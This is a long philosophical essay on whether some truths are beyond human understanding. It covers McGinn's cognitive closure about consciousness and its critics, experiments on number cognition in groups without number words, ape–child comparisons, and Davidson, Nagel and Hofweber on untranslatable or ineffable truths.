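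Scientists also infer the existence of things they cannot perceive, so P might be one of those. McGinn replies that such inferences lead only to concepts of the same general sort as the concepts people already have of what they perceive. For example, people arrived at the concept of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. Explaining what people perceive in the brain, he argues, requires further physical properties but not consciousness, because they don't perceive consciousness there. McGinn concludes that it won't require P either, so people will never have a reason to introduce P.

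If McGinn is right, the limit is qualitative. He says in a note that people's descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still be unable to solve the problem if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. He also suspects that the explanation is fairly simple, because consciousness appeared early in evolution and is found throughout the animal kingdom. On this view, people fail to find the explanation because their minds form the wrong sort of concepts.

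To show that a creature could be in this position, McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as the Scottish philosopher David Hume thought human ideas were. Such a mind might notice that a gas exerts more pressure as it gets hotter, and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of a molecule. Dennett asked for an example of this kind of creature, but he wanted a real one.

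### Where the argument could fail

There might be no such property as P. Some philosophers hold that conscious states are brain states, in which case nothing needs to connect them. Pavlov (2024), in *Mysterianism on the Frontiers of the Philosophy of Mind and Cognitive Science*, reports that the philosopher Jesse Prinz compares this identity to that of Lewis Carroll and Charles Dodgson. To know that Carroll was Dodgson, people need good grounds for believing that Dodgson wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, but not an intuitive grasp of how one man could be both. McGinn replies that philosophers who hold such theories only assert that experience is physical, and leave out how it feels.

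McGinn has good reason to say that introspection alone won't reveal P. Some functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, think people could find P by analysing the concept of pain. McGinn objects that if our concepts already contained the answer, it would be amazing that anyone had ever been puzzled. This objection is weak, because people can be puzzled for centuries by what follows from their own concepts, as mathematicians often are.

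McGinn also argues that a general theory of consciousness would have to explain bats' experience of sonar, and that nobody could understand the explanation without grasping what that experience is like. If humans cannot grasp this, as Nagel argued, they cannot understand the general theory. The argument depends on Nagel's disputed claim about points of view. Even if it succeeds, people might still be able to explain human consciousness.

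The argument about perception relies on what people can imagine, and Nagel's example of the Martians shows that this is weak evidence. But McGinn agrees that science often deals with things nobody can perceive, so his conclusion depends mainly on his claim about inference, which is open to several objections.

Scientists do sometimes introduce concepts that are very unlike anything they have perceived. According to Chomsky, Galileo and his successors thought that they understood something only if they could explain it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acts between bodies that don't touch. Newton called this "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it, but later physicists got used to it. Physicists could not have arrived at the concept just by imagining familiar objects on a different scale. McGinn could reply that gravity still explains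 the motion of physical bodies, so physicists inferred a physical property from physical data.

A more serious objection is that McGinn considers only inferences from what people perceive in the brain. Researchers can also ask people what they are experiencing and compare the answers with their brain activity. P isn't needed to explain the brain activity alone, but it is needed to explain why particular brain activity goes with particular experiences. McGinn himself reasons this way when he argues that P must exist. He could reply that this reasoning shows only that P exists, not what it is. But he would then need a new argument that people could never find out more, because his claim about inference covered only physical data.

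McGinn also admits that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection. He suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts the way humans form mathematical ones, perhaps God's, might find the problem easy. But if humans can form even some concepts this way, perception and introspection are not their only sources of concepts. McGinn would therefore have to show that no mathematical concept could help people identify P, and he doesn't.

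In a 1993 book, McGinn gave a broader reason for expecting people to fail to explain consciousness. He suggested that humans understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws by which these combine, as in physics, geometry and linguistics. Pavlov illustrates the difficulty with an imagined red sphere. People can separate its redness from its roundness, but it doesn't seem right to say that the image is made of neurons. Vlerick replies that not all science works by combining elements. Epidemiology and economics, for example, rely heavily on statistics, and nobody knows what methods people will invent in future.

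Chomsky recalls Bertrand Russell's observation in 1927 that the laws of chemistry could not yet be reduced to those of physics. They could never have been reduced to the physics of that time. Quantum theory instead united the two sciences by changing physics, while chemistry stayed almost the same. Chomsky thinks neuroscience may also have to change before anyone can connect it with the mind. The example is only mildly encouraging, since chemistry and physics both deal with matter, and McGinn's problem is how matter gives rise to experience.

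### An answer that people could state but not grasp

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's argument has a more basic fault. They distinguish cognitive closure from what they call psychological closure, the inability to make intuitive sense of a true theory, and argue that McGinn sets out to show the first but gives evidence only of the second. In the passages they quote, he writes that it is "numbingly difficult" to make sense of how consciousness arises from matter, and that "the head spins". This may accurately describe how the problem feels, but people may still be able to state an answer that baffles them, as with quantum theory.

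Vlerick and Boudry add that an intuitive grasp is not a reliable sign of truth either. For centuries people found it easy to understand the theory that the sun goes round the earth. The problem of consciousness could also be badly framed. Nobody will discover how an immortal soul enters and leaves the body if there are no souls, and asking how mind emerges from matter might be a similar mistake. They claim only that McGinn has not shown consciousness to be beyond human explanation, and don't claim to have shown that humans can explain it.

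Their objection works well against his argument about perception, where he asks whether any property we could imagine perceiving would "allay the feeling of mystery", a question about what people would find intelligible. It works less well against his argument about inference, which concerns where concepts come from. If people could not form the concept of P, they could not state a theory that used it, even if they were willing to accept a baffling answer.

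McGinn had also considered a similar objection in 1989. Perhaps the link between brain and mind will always seem mysterious because people know the brain by perception and the mind by introspection, so they might already have the explanation without recognising it. McGinn replied that people have no such trouble connecting what they see with what they touch. He thought that if God offered them P, the property that explains the link, "on a plate", the mystery would disappear. He therefore believed that people could never find the answer but would grasp it if they somehow had it, so he didn't simply confuse being unable to find it with being unable to grasp it. Vlerick and Boudry's list of the positions people might be in omits this possibility. However, nobody has ever been given P, and McGinn offers little reason to be confident about how people would react.

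Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu (2020), in *An Evaluation of McGinn's Thesis of Cognitive Closure*, defends McGinn by arguing that representing a theory correctly is not enough for cognitive access to what it describes. On this view, someone who could recite the true theory of consciousness without any inner grasp of it would lack that access. But physicists seem to have access to what quantum theory describes, so defenders of McGinn need to explain why consciousness should be different.

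I think Pavlov's explanation is the best reply available to McGinn. Calculations and experiments support the theory that space-time is curved, so physicists can tell that it is right even if they can't imagine it. People can also state many conflicting theories of consciousness, and one may be true, but nothing comparable shows which. Pavlov suggests that only an intuitive grasp could show which one is true, because the true theory would make it clear how the brain produces experience.

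Experiments can rule out some of these theories. If a theory predicts that a certain kind of brain activity always comes with experience, and people who show that activity report no experience, that is evidence against the theory. But experiments cannot decide between two theories that make the same predictions about everything people will do and report, and differ only on whether or why people feel anything. An intuitive grasp of one theory is a doubtful reason to choose it, since many people have intuitively grasped false theories. If nothing else could settle the matter, people might be able to state the true theory but never know that it was true, much as they will never know whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was odd or even. That limit would be different from McGinn's, because he argued that people cannot even form the concepts the true theory needs.

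The disagreement is partly about what an explanation has to achieve. Chomsky argues that after Newton, scientists quietly lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to finding intelligible theories about it. He still counts gravity among the mysteries, whereas Vlerick and Boudry would say that people have access to it because they have an accurate theory of it. Suppose neuroscientists could predict every detail of a person's experience from the state of their brain, but nobody understood why the two went together. Vlerick and Boudry could count this as a success, but McGinn would say that the scientists had described the link without explaining it.

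### Minds that evolved to survive

Evolution seems to offer a simpler argument for closure. Human brains evolved because they helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, and explaining consciousness wouldn't have helped them do either. In an 1881 letter that Vlerick and Boudry quote, Darwin described a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind descended from those of lower animals could be trusted. His worry was about whether human beliefs are reliable, while the argument for closure is about whether there are truths people can't think of at all, and a mind could have either defect without the other.

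McGinn develops the evolutionary argument in a more recent essay, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, which extends closure to almost everything minds do. For example, people cannot see behind themselves, attend to everything at once, remember most of their past, follow very long arguments or always feel compassion when they should. McGinn proposes a "law of biological closure" that every organism can know some things and not others.

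Most of these examples are limits of degree. A mirror lets people see behind them, and a written record makes up for a poor memory. The examples show that human minds have many limits, which nobody disputes, but they give little support to the claim that consciousness is beyond people in principle.

In the essay, McGinn also rejects Chomsky's explanation of why minds have limits. He sees no reason why being good at knowing some things should make a mind bad at knowing others. In 1989 he thought people's skill at understanding matter might prevent them from understanding the mind. He now thinks minds are limited because mental abilities use energy, so animals evolve only the ones they need.

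Yet people know a great deal that never helped anyone survive. McGinn accepts this in a note and explains such knowledge as a by-product of useful abilities. He says other subjects are closed because they are not by-products, and that people must consider these case by case. This qualification removes most of the argument's force. The extraterrestrials imagined by Boudry and colleagues reasoned from evolution in much the same way, and were wrong about curved space-time. To show that consciousness is different, McGinn would have to show that the abilities that produced physics cannot also produce an explanation of consciousness. He needs something like his 1989 argument to do so, because an appeal to evolution alone doesn't establish this.

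Vlerick objects that arguments from biology consider the brain without the tools that extend it. McGinn once compared thinking with moving, saying that people walk easily, learn to swim with effort, and shouldn't even try to fly. Vlerick points out that people do fly in aeroplanes.

McGinn might answer that no amount of extra computing power would solve a problem that requires a new kind of concept. Vlerick anticipates this reply and argues that tools also change how people think. Immanuel Kant held that people could conceive of space and time only as absolute and independent of each other. If he had been right, nobody could have thought of relativity, but Einstein did, with the help of mathematics and the work of earlier scientists. Vlerick concludes that proving closure would require showing that no possible tool could overcome the limit.

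Nobody is likely to prove that, since nobody can list all the tools people might invent. But a limit could exist without anyone being able to prove it, and Vlerick accepts that some things may be beyond human reach. The comparison with flight is also imperfect, because people have no test for an explanation of consciousness as clear as whether an aeroplane stays in the air. A new tool might therefore lead them to the right theory without their being able to recognise it.

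## How number words and mathematics extend human thought

Vlerick's claim that tools change how people think is easiest to examine in the case of number words, which most people learn before they start school. Anyone who can count can tell nine sheep from ten and remember the next day how many there were. Some languages have no words for such numbers, and psychologists have tested how well speakers of these languages can do the same.

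### Matching objects without number words

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers who live along the Maici River in the Brazilian Amazon. Peter Gordon, in *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), described them as counting "one, two, many" and asked whether they could think about larger exact numbers. He was testing the strongest form of the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf's idea, that a person's language determines what they can think.

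Gordon worked with seven villagers, but four men provided most of his data. He set out up to ten objects and asked each person to put down the same number of batteries. When he laid out a simple row, people were right about 75% of the time, even with the largest sets. When he turned his row at right angles to theirs, or let them see the objects for only a second, they did well with two or three objects but were almost always wrong with the largest sets.

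Pirahã speakers' average answer was close to the correct number, but their answers spread out more as the number grew. The standard deviation was about 15% of the number, or a little more than one for eight objects. College students make errors of about the same size when they estimate quantities. Gordon thought that Pirahã speakers were recognising up to about three things exactly and estimating larger quantities, two abilities that people share with other animals. He concluded that their language prevented them from representing even four or five exactly.

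Edward Gibson's laboratory at MIT questions this in *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, because Gordon's participants may have thought he wanted only a rough match. Gordon took the accuracy of their average answers as a sign that they understood the task, but the averages would have been just as accurate if the participants had been aiming for roughly the right number.

Gibson and his collaborators therefore repeated the experiment with 14 Pirahã adults (Frank, Everett and colleagues, 2008, *Number as a cognitive technology*). They first demonstrated most of the tasks with two and three objects and corrected any mistakes. They then set out spools of thread and asked each person to put out the same number of balloons. People were right in 54 of 56 trials when the spools were in an evenly spaced row, and in 50 of 56 when they were in irregular groups. They were right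 in only 24 of 56 trials when the row stretched away from them, and in the same number when the experimenter hid the row behind a folder. Nine of the adults also watched the spools drop one by one into a cup they could not see into, and were right in 12 of 36 trials.

Frank and colleagues also found that the language has no word even for "one". When they added spools one at a time, everyone used the word *hói* for a single spool. When they started with ten and took spools away, some speakers used *hói* for as many as six, so it probably means something like "few".

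People whose language has no word for "one" still knew that a row of balloons did not match a row of spools if it had one balloon too many. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words do not create the idea of exact quantity. They called the words a "cognitive technology", a tool for keeping track of a quantity when the objects are out of sight. They acknowledged a gap in their evidence, because a person can match two rows by putting one balloon beside each spool without representing the total.

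Researchers still disagree about how well Pirahã speakers match objects in plain view. Frank and colleagues suspected that Gordon's participants did worse because his batteries rolled about on an uneven surface. But when another team repeated the task, participants again failed to match more than three objects consistently. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* summarises three studies of the Pirahã and presents their findings as a clear example of language improving people's ability to recognise quantities above three.

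Speakers of Mundurukú, another Amazonian language, have no words for numbers above five. *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (2004) reports that they can compare and add much larger quantities approximately but fail at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five.

### Deaf adults who use money but cannot count

Pirahã life differs from the life of people who count in many ways besides language, and perhaps Pirahã speakers have little use for exact numbers. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues looked for people who lacked number words but did have a use for exact numbers. *Number without a language model* (2011) describes four deaf adults in Nicaragua who could not hear Spanish and had never learned a sign language. These "homesigners" communicate with their families and friends through gestures they invented. They have jobs and earn money, and all four could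 recognise banknotes and tell which was worth more.

Spaepen and colleagues gave the homesigners six matching tasks, some with poker chips and some with knocks on the fist. The homesigners were right 93% of the time for sets of one to three and 33% for larger sets. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school scored 91% on the larger sets, and two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94%, so neither lack of schooling nor deafness can explain the homesigners' errors.

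Another task tested whether the homesigners understood that a set has an exact number. An experimenter put objects in a box and held up fingers to show how many there were. She then stirred the objects, left them alone, took one out, put it back or doubled the number. The homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time when the number stayed the same. They never repeated it when the number changed, and nearly always adjusted it in the right direction. So they knew that removing one object from a large set changes its number, even though they often could not give the new number.

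The homesigners sometimes used their fingers as a tally, raising one for each object they could see. None of them did this for knocks on the fist, where a tally would have helped most because the knocks leave nothing to look at. Their hands were busy in that task, but two of the more capable participants still did not use their fingers when the experimenter switched to toe taps.

When people saw a card for only a second or two, the homesigners gave the right number for about 31% of the larger sets and the hearing Nicaraguans for about 34%. The hearing group did much better only when it had time to count. Learning number words had apparently not helped these people see how many things there were, but it let them find out by counting.

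Homesigners lack a conventional language, so something other than missing number words might explain their difficulty with exact numbers. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) avoided this problem in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* by testing 30 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, who share a language and culture but differ in how far they can count. On a simple matching task, people switched from exact answers to estimates within the range they could count. Pitt and colleagues concluded that language makes concepts of large exact numbers possible. Gibson told Medical Xpress (2022) that people could also use their fingers, but that even five or six requires "some kind of independent representation".

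Whether people without number words lack a concept or only a way to remember quantities depends on which concept we mean. The homesigners have the concept of an exact quantity, and Pirahã speakers probably do too. But the homesigners seem to lack a concept of exactly seven that they could apply equally to sheep, chips and knocks. For a number that large, having the concept may amount to little more than having a symbol and a reliable rule for using it. If so, a person who learns a way to record seven also becomes able to think about seven.

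Lessons would close the gap between people who count and people who don't, so it is a difference of degree. Frank and colleagues add that other animals cannot handle exact numbers as human adults do, even after extensive training. This raises the question of why people learn so much more from being taught.

### Why children learn so much from other people

Human children may be unusually good at learning from others, an idea that *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) calls the cultural intelligence hypothesis. On this view, children develop special skills early for communicating, copying and working out what other people intend. They use these skills to learn the language, tools and practices of their group, which no individual could have invented alone. A child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human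 abilities.

The main alternative is that humans simply have more memory, faster learning and better reasoning, as in Cantlon and Piantadosi's information-capacity view. Herrmann and colleagues reasoned that a general advantage should make young children better than apes at everything, but that children should lead mainly on social tasks if the cultural hypothesis is right. The team gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school.

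| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Comparing and adding quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks as a whole, but scored about twice as high on the social ones. The children's results with quantities also fit the experiments on number words. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people start out with about the same grasp of quantity as great apes and go further once adults begin to teach them.

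Some of the individual results fit the hypothesis less well than the totals do. Children did better than both species of ape on three of the four physical tasks about causes, such as working out which container held a reward from the noise it made. Herrmann and colleagues therefore admit that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. That would be closer to the view of Penn and colleagues, who deny that apes reason about unobservable causes.

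The main criticism is that the apes and the children were tested under different conditions. De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that a human ran every task, so only the children were tested by a member of their own species. The children also sat with a parent and heard spoken instructions, while the apes were alone and confined. Chimpanzees do learn from other chimpanzees, and wild groups have different traditions.

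Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences would have affected the physical tasks too, where the chimpanzees did as well as the children. The children were also shyer with unfamiliar people and objects than the apes were, and the only study that had compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference between them. But Herrmann and colleagues also said that apes are skilled social learners who often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, whereas children more often copy the exact method. The 10% score, the most dramatic result in the table, may therefore reflect chimpanzees' preferences more than their ability to learn.

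Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, consider upbringing a more serious problem. Most apes in such studies have spent their lives in institutions, with little experience of people pointing at things, while the children have seen it every day. In an earlier experiment, two apes raised among people used pointing to find hidden objects about as well as children did. Two apes are too few to establish much. But if apes do better after a human upbringing, experience of human culture explains part of the gap, and inborn social skills explain less of it than Herrmann and colleagues believe.

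The tests may also not be sensitive enough. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were surprisingly similar to the apes'. Either monkeys and apes think more alike than most researchers assumed, or the tasks miss important differences. If the tasks miss differences between monkeys and apes, they may also miss differences between apes and two-year-olds in physical reasoning.

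Accumulated culture probably accounts for much of the difference between an adult human and an adult chimpanzee, because nobody is born able to do long division. This leaves open whether the underlying gap is one of degree or of kind. Apes also learn from others, so a modest advantage in social learning could grow into an enormous difference over thousands of generations. But access to culture cannot explain the whole difference if, as Penn and colleagues argue, only human children get so much out of it.

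### Corners that nobody can picture

Mathematics can help people reason about quantities that are hard to see at a glance, and even about objects they cannot see at all. The tesseract, or four-dimensional cube, is a good example because the calculation is easy.

One number locates a point on a line one unit long, with the ends at 0 and 1. Locating a point in a square takes two numbers, and the corners are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). A cube takes three numbers, each either 0 or 1 at a corner, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 corners. A tesseract takes four numbers, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners, from (0,0,0,0) to (1,1,1,1).

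The same notation also lets us count the edges. An edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one number, such as (0,0,0,0) and (0,0,1,0). Each corner has four numbers that could change, so four edges meet there. Multiplying the 16 corners by 4 counts every edge twice, once from each end, so there are 32 edges. Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between opposite corners as √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, twice the length of a side.

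One of those corners is hard to picture because its four edges are all at right angles to one another, and the space we can imagine has room for only three such edges. If we drop the fourth number and draw what remains, the 16 corners fall on the eight corners of an ordinary cube, two to each, and the picture no longer shows what makes the object a tesseract. The written list still distinguishes all 16 corners. As with the number seven, people reason correctly by following rules for symbols when they cannot take in the thing directly.

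Quantum theory also lets people calculate what they cannot picture, and experiments can test the results. Physicists describe a particle with amplitudes, and they square the size of an amplitude to get a probability. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, each with an amplitude of ½. If only one route is open, the particle arrives with a probability of (½)² = ¼. If both are open, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring, which gives (½ + ½)² = 1, so the particle always arrives. If both are open but one amplitude is −½, the sum is zero and the particle never arrives, although it sometimes would if either route were closed. The arithmetic is simple, but the result makes no sense for a ball, because opening a second route would not stop a ball from arriving by the first.

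There is no single agreed mathematical description of a quantum state to get used to. Boudry and colleagues explain that amplitudes are usually complex numbers, which have a direction as well as a size, and that physicists can avoid amplitudes by using "Wigner functions", which resemble ordinary probability distributions but can be negative. Both methods predict the same results, and physicists don't try to agree on which gives the true picture.

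This makes quantum theory a less straightforward case of representational access than the tesseract. The list of corners fully specifies how many corners there are and which ones an edge joins. Quantum theory describes what happens in experiments extremely accurately, but a sceptic could say that it doesn't describe what a particle is doing between measurements. Boudry and colleagues treat the accuracy of the predictions as enough to show access to the quantum world. It does show that people have some access, but the theory could predict everything correctly and still leave out some facts about that world.

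Boudry and colleagues point out that the metaphors that give physicists some intuition for quantum mechanics can build on one another. The physicist Ernest Rutherford compared an atom to the solar system. The idea that planets orbit the sun had itself once been hard to accept, and Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop. Boudry and colleagues also quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who says that a moving earth and deadly microscopic organisms once offended common sense as much as quantum mechanics does now. But people had trouble believing those ideas, not picturing them, and could imagine a moving earth long before they accepted that it moves. Their history therefore gives us less reason to expect that anyone will learn to picture four edges all at right angles to one another.

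### Whether tools have a limit

Boudry and colleagues argue from examples like these that there is no known bound on what people can represent, because people can keep combining their tools in new ways. Writing preserves a calculation that nobody could hold in mind, mathematics provides rules for continuing it, a computer can apply the rules faster than any person, and other scientists can build on the result. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which can do only certain tasks, while people with their tools are more like universal computers.

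This is why Vlerick wanted proof that no possible tool could help before anyone called a problem closed. Boudry and colleagues add that McGinn couldn't have such proof about consciousness without knowing more about it than his own theory allows. The objection is weaker against Hofweber, who expects some facts to be out of reach but doesn't claim to know which ones.

Progress could still slow down. Boudry and colleagues quote the physicist Max Planck, who observed that every scientific advance makes the next one harder and requires more division of labour. People could therefore reach a practical limit even if no limit exists in principle.

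A pessimist could also reply by citing Boudry and colleagues' own statement that scientific instruments translate physical phenomena into a format "digestible by our human senses". If so, however much a tool can detect or calculate, its results must still reach an unaided mind, and better tools would not increase what that mind can take in.

This reply underestimates how much a simple result can convey. Any speaker can remember the short word "seven", and it preserves the exact number that a homesigner loses when the chips go out of sight. Four digits are enough to identify a corner that nobody can picture. A symbol doesn't have to resemble what it represents, so the limits of the senses and the imagination are not automatically limits on what people can represent. The mind that receives the result has also changed in one important respect, by learning the rules for using the symbols.

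Computers make the reply harder to dismiss because they can do the reasoning as well as give the result. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science: Can we overcome cognitive limitations?*, calls such reasoning "externalized deductions" and argues that they escape the limits that human reasoning places on both narrative and mathematical models. A climate model may produce a forecast that anyone can read, using more calculations than a person could follow in a lifetime. The same difficulty in following the steps arises when a computer checks a proof. Even if people can state any of these conclusions, their unaided minds limit how much of the reasoning they can take in.

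Someone also has to see what a tool is for. The homesigners used their fingers to count objects they could see, yet never thought of using them to count knocks. A more powerful tool might also go unused because nobody recognised the problem it could solve. This obstacle can be overcome, since a teacher could show a homesigner how to count knocks on their fingers in a few minutes, but humanity as a whole has no such teacher.

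The pessimist's reply would succeed completely only if some truths could not be expressed in any symbols that people could learn to use. More memory and faster computers would not help with such truths. The examples of seven sheep and 16 corners cannot rule out such truths, because in both cases people found symbols that worked.

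## Whether a thought no human could express makes sense

A truth that no learnable symbols could express would be out of reach in a way that seven sheep and the corners of a tesseract are not. Some philosophers doubt that the idea of such a truth makes sense. The best-known argument for this doubt is in Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974).

Davidson argued against the view that different cultures or periods organise experience with different systems of categories, or conceptual schemes, and that a thought in one scheme may have no counterpart in another. He noticed that people who held this view undermined it with their own examples. Whorf held that English and Hopi, a Native American language, could not "be calibrated", yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the vocabulary that came after a scientific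 revolution to describe how scientists thought before it. An idea that someone can explain in English is not beyond English speakers. Davidson had human cultures and scientists in mind, but if his argument works, it applies to aliens and gods too.

### Languages that nobody could translate

Davidson first treats having a conceptual scheme as having a language. French and English speakers can share a scheme because each language translates into the other. Two schemes would be completely different only if no significant part of one language translated into the other.

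Suppose we met creatures that exchanged long series of clicks. To show that they were making statements, we would need evidence about what they believed and intended, and it is hard to see how we could credit them with detailed beliefs without working out what some of the clicks meant. This suggests that nothing could count as an untranslatable language. Davidson agreed but wanted an argument for it, because simply asserting it would come close to making translatability part of the definition of a language.

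Davidson also considered whether a chain of translations could lead to a language we can't translate. Perhaps Saturnian translates into English and Plutonian translates into Saturnian, but Plutonian doesn't translate into English. He replied that we would first have to know that the Saturnian speaker was translating Plutonian. If the speaker told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian correctly.

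Davidson needed a way to tell whether something is a language without relying on translation. Defenders of conceptual schemes usually say that a scheme organises or fits either the world or our experience of it. Davidson argued that organising requires separate things to organise. People organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and someone told to organise only the closet wouldn't know what to do. Likewise, a language can organise the world only by sorting the things in it. To tell that an alien language did this, we would have to recognise the things it sorted, and we would then have enough in common with its speakers to translate much of what they said.

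The idea of fitting the world applies to whole sentences and theories. A theory can fit all the evidence anyone has and still be false, but defenders of conceptual schemes mean fitting all possible evidence, past, present and future. Davidson argued that a theory that does this is true. A scheme different from ours would then be a language whose sentences are largely true but don't translate into ours. Whether that idea makes sense depends on whether we understand truth apart from translation, and Davidson thought we don't.

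He based this on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski. According to Tarski, a satisfactory theory of truth for a language has to imply a statement like this one for every sentence of the language:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The left side names a German sentence and the right side translates it into English. Together, all such statements for German settle which German sentences are true. Davidson thought Tarski's test captured our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth. The test relies on translation, so if a sentence had no translation, we would have nothing to write after "if and only if".

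This doesn't show that an untranslatable sentence could not be true. Tarski's test requires a translation into whatever language the theory's author is using, which need not be English. A community might have a language with no words like "because", "cause" or "explain", and its members might be unable to learn any. They would have nothing to write after "'The street is wet because it rained' is true if and only if", so they couldn't say what it would take for the sentence to be true. It could still be true, and they might even suspect that foreigners who kept saying it to each other meant something by it.

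Davidson's argument works best against languages that can't be translated at all, and he deals more briefly with those that can be translated in part. If a friend with a clear view of a ketch says "Look at that handsome yawl", the friend has either confused two kinds of two-masted boat or uses the word "yawl" differently than we do. We usually choose the second explanation, because we can't interpret people at all without assuming that most of their beliefs are true, an assumption Davidson calls charity. He concludes that when people think differently from us, no evidence can force us to say that they have different concepts rather than different beliefs.

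But in the boat example, each person can describe everything the other can. The worry about human limits is that another mind might express everything people can and more. Davidson says in passing that he will neglect such asymmetries. He also accepts that one language may have a predicate with no match in another, as long as enough of the rest translates to make the failure of translation intelligible.

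This allows for an alien that talks about food, weather and travel in ways we can easily translate, but also makes some statements that neither it nor we can put into English. If other aliens argued with it about these statements and used them to make predictions that came true, we would have good reason to think the statements meant something. By Hofweber's test, any facts they expressed would be completely ineffable for humans.

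### People who never think beyond the level of a nine-year-old

Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out and criticises this reply. Nagel took Davidson to be an idealist who believed that nothing exists unless people could conceive of it. He wrote that this view seems "crazily self-important" at first sight, since people are such a small part of the universe.

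As Nagel understood them, idealists think that general ideas such as existence and truth can't extend beyond our specific ideas of what exists or is true. To show that they can, he imagined people who have a mental age of nine all their lives. Such people could not represent Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, or Gödel's theorem, which concerns the limits of mathematical proof (Filcheva 2017, *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*). One of them might still believe, correctly, that there are truths none of them will ever conceive. Nagel then imagined beings as far above us as we are above these people. If such beings are possible, there may also be truths that we will never conceive.

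This is a better comparison than the one with squirrels, because the nine-year-olds have a language and understand what truth is. Dennett's point that a monkey isn't baffled by electrons doesn't apply to them, since they can wonder what they are missing.

The nine-year-olds' belief that there are truths they will never conceive would make sense even if nobody could state those truths. We know their belief is correct because we can write down Maxwell's equations, and nobody can do the equivalent for us. This is an important difference in evidence, but the nine-year-olds could understand their belief without ever having heard of us, and the equations would still hold if everyone who understood them died. If "there are truths we will never conceive" makes sense when they say it, it should make sense when we say it. The example therefore supports the view that the claim is coherent, but it gives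 much less reason to think the claim is true of humans, since a being that could conceive of everything might also wonder about its limits.

Davidson could reply that the nine-year-olds' word "true" might cover only what they can express, which would make their belief false. But if they used the word just as we do in every conversation we could have with them, it would be odd to translate it as anything but "true". Davidson's own principle of charity also supports this translation, since it makes their belief correct.

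Edward argues that Nagel left Davidson's reasoning unanswered. Nagel explained why it is natural to think that some truths are beyond us, but he never discussed Davidson's appeal to Tarski. Edward compares this to arguing against determinism just by explaining why people find it natural to believe in free will. The community without "because" provides part of the missing answer, since its members could use Davidson's argument to conclude wrongly that no truth is beyond their language.

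Edward also thinks that Nagel attacked a claim Davidson never made. Davidson denied that there are truths people cannot express, but he did not deny that there are truths they cannot understand. Edward imagines a child who knows how to play chess and watches a player resign. The other players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child knows what a king and a move are but still can't follow the explanation, and tests show that the child can follow only simpler cases. In Edward's later note, *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, the child can follow an explanation of checkmate in two moves, but explanations of checkmate in four are too long. Davidson can accept that there may be truths people could state in words they know but could never understand.

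The same may be true of Nagel's nine-year-olds. If they speak English, their language can state Maxwell's equations, and they could learn to recite them. They would then lack understanding rather than a means of expression, so the example would not count against Davidson. It would count against him only if they could never acquire the concepts, so that the words needed to state the equations were part of other people's English but not theirs.

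### Hofweber's argument that no fact is ineffable

Hofweber used the squirrel example and several other arguments to make the case for ineffable facts. He thinks the case is good if the usual view of facts is right, but that this view is probably wrong because of what people are doing when they talk about facts.

On the usual view, the words "that grass is green" in "Sue said that grass is green" name a thing called a proposition. On this view, the world contains a great many propositions, whether or not anyone can express them, and the true ones are facts or correspond to facts. It would then be surprising if human minds could represent them all. Hofweber argues that the words specify what Sue said without naming anything.

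An obvious difficulty for this view is that if Sue said that grass is green, then she said something, and "something" seems to require a thing that she said. Hofweber replies that if "My daughter wants a unicorn" is true, it follows that she wants something, although there are no unicorns. In this use, "something" stands in for other words, and "She wants something" is true if at least one way of completing "She wants…" is true. "Everything" can work the same way, except that every completion must be true.

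If Hofweber is right, the claim that people can express every fact amounts to an endless list: people can express that grass is green, that snow is white, and so on for each sentence of our language. Every entry is true because the sentence in it expresses the fact. For "some fact is ineffable" to be true, some sentence would have to complete "It is ineffable that…" correctly, but any sentence we put there would refute the claim by expressing the fact.

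Hofweber refines the list by allowing its sentences to contain words like "it" that can stand for any object, since people can use "it" to talk about an object they have no other way of naming. This also answers the argument that some facts are ineffable because there are more real numbers than sentences. The words "it is a real number" express a different fact for each number that "it" stands for, so having fewer sentences than numbers doesn't make any of those facts ineffable.

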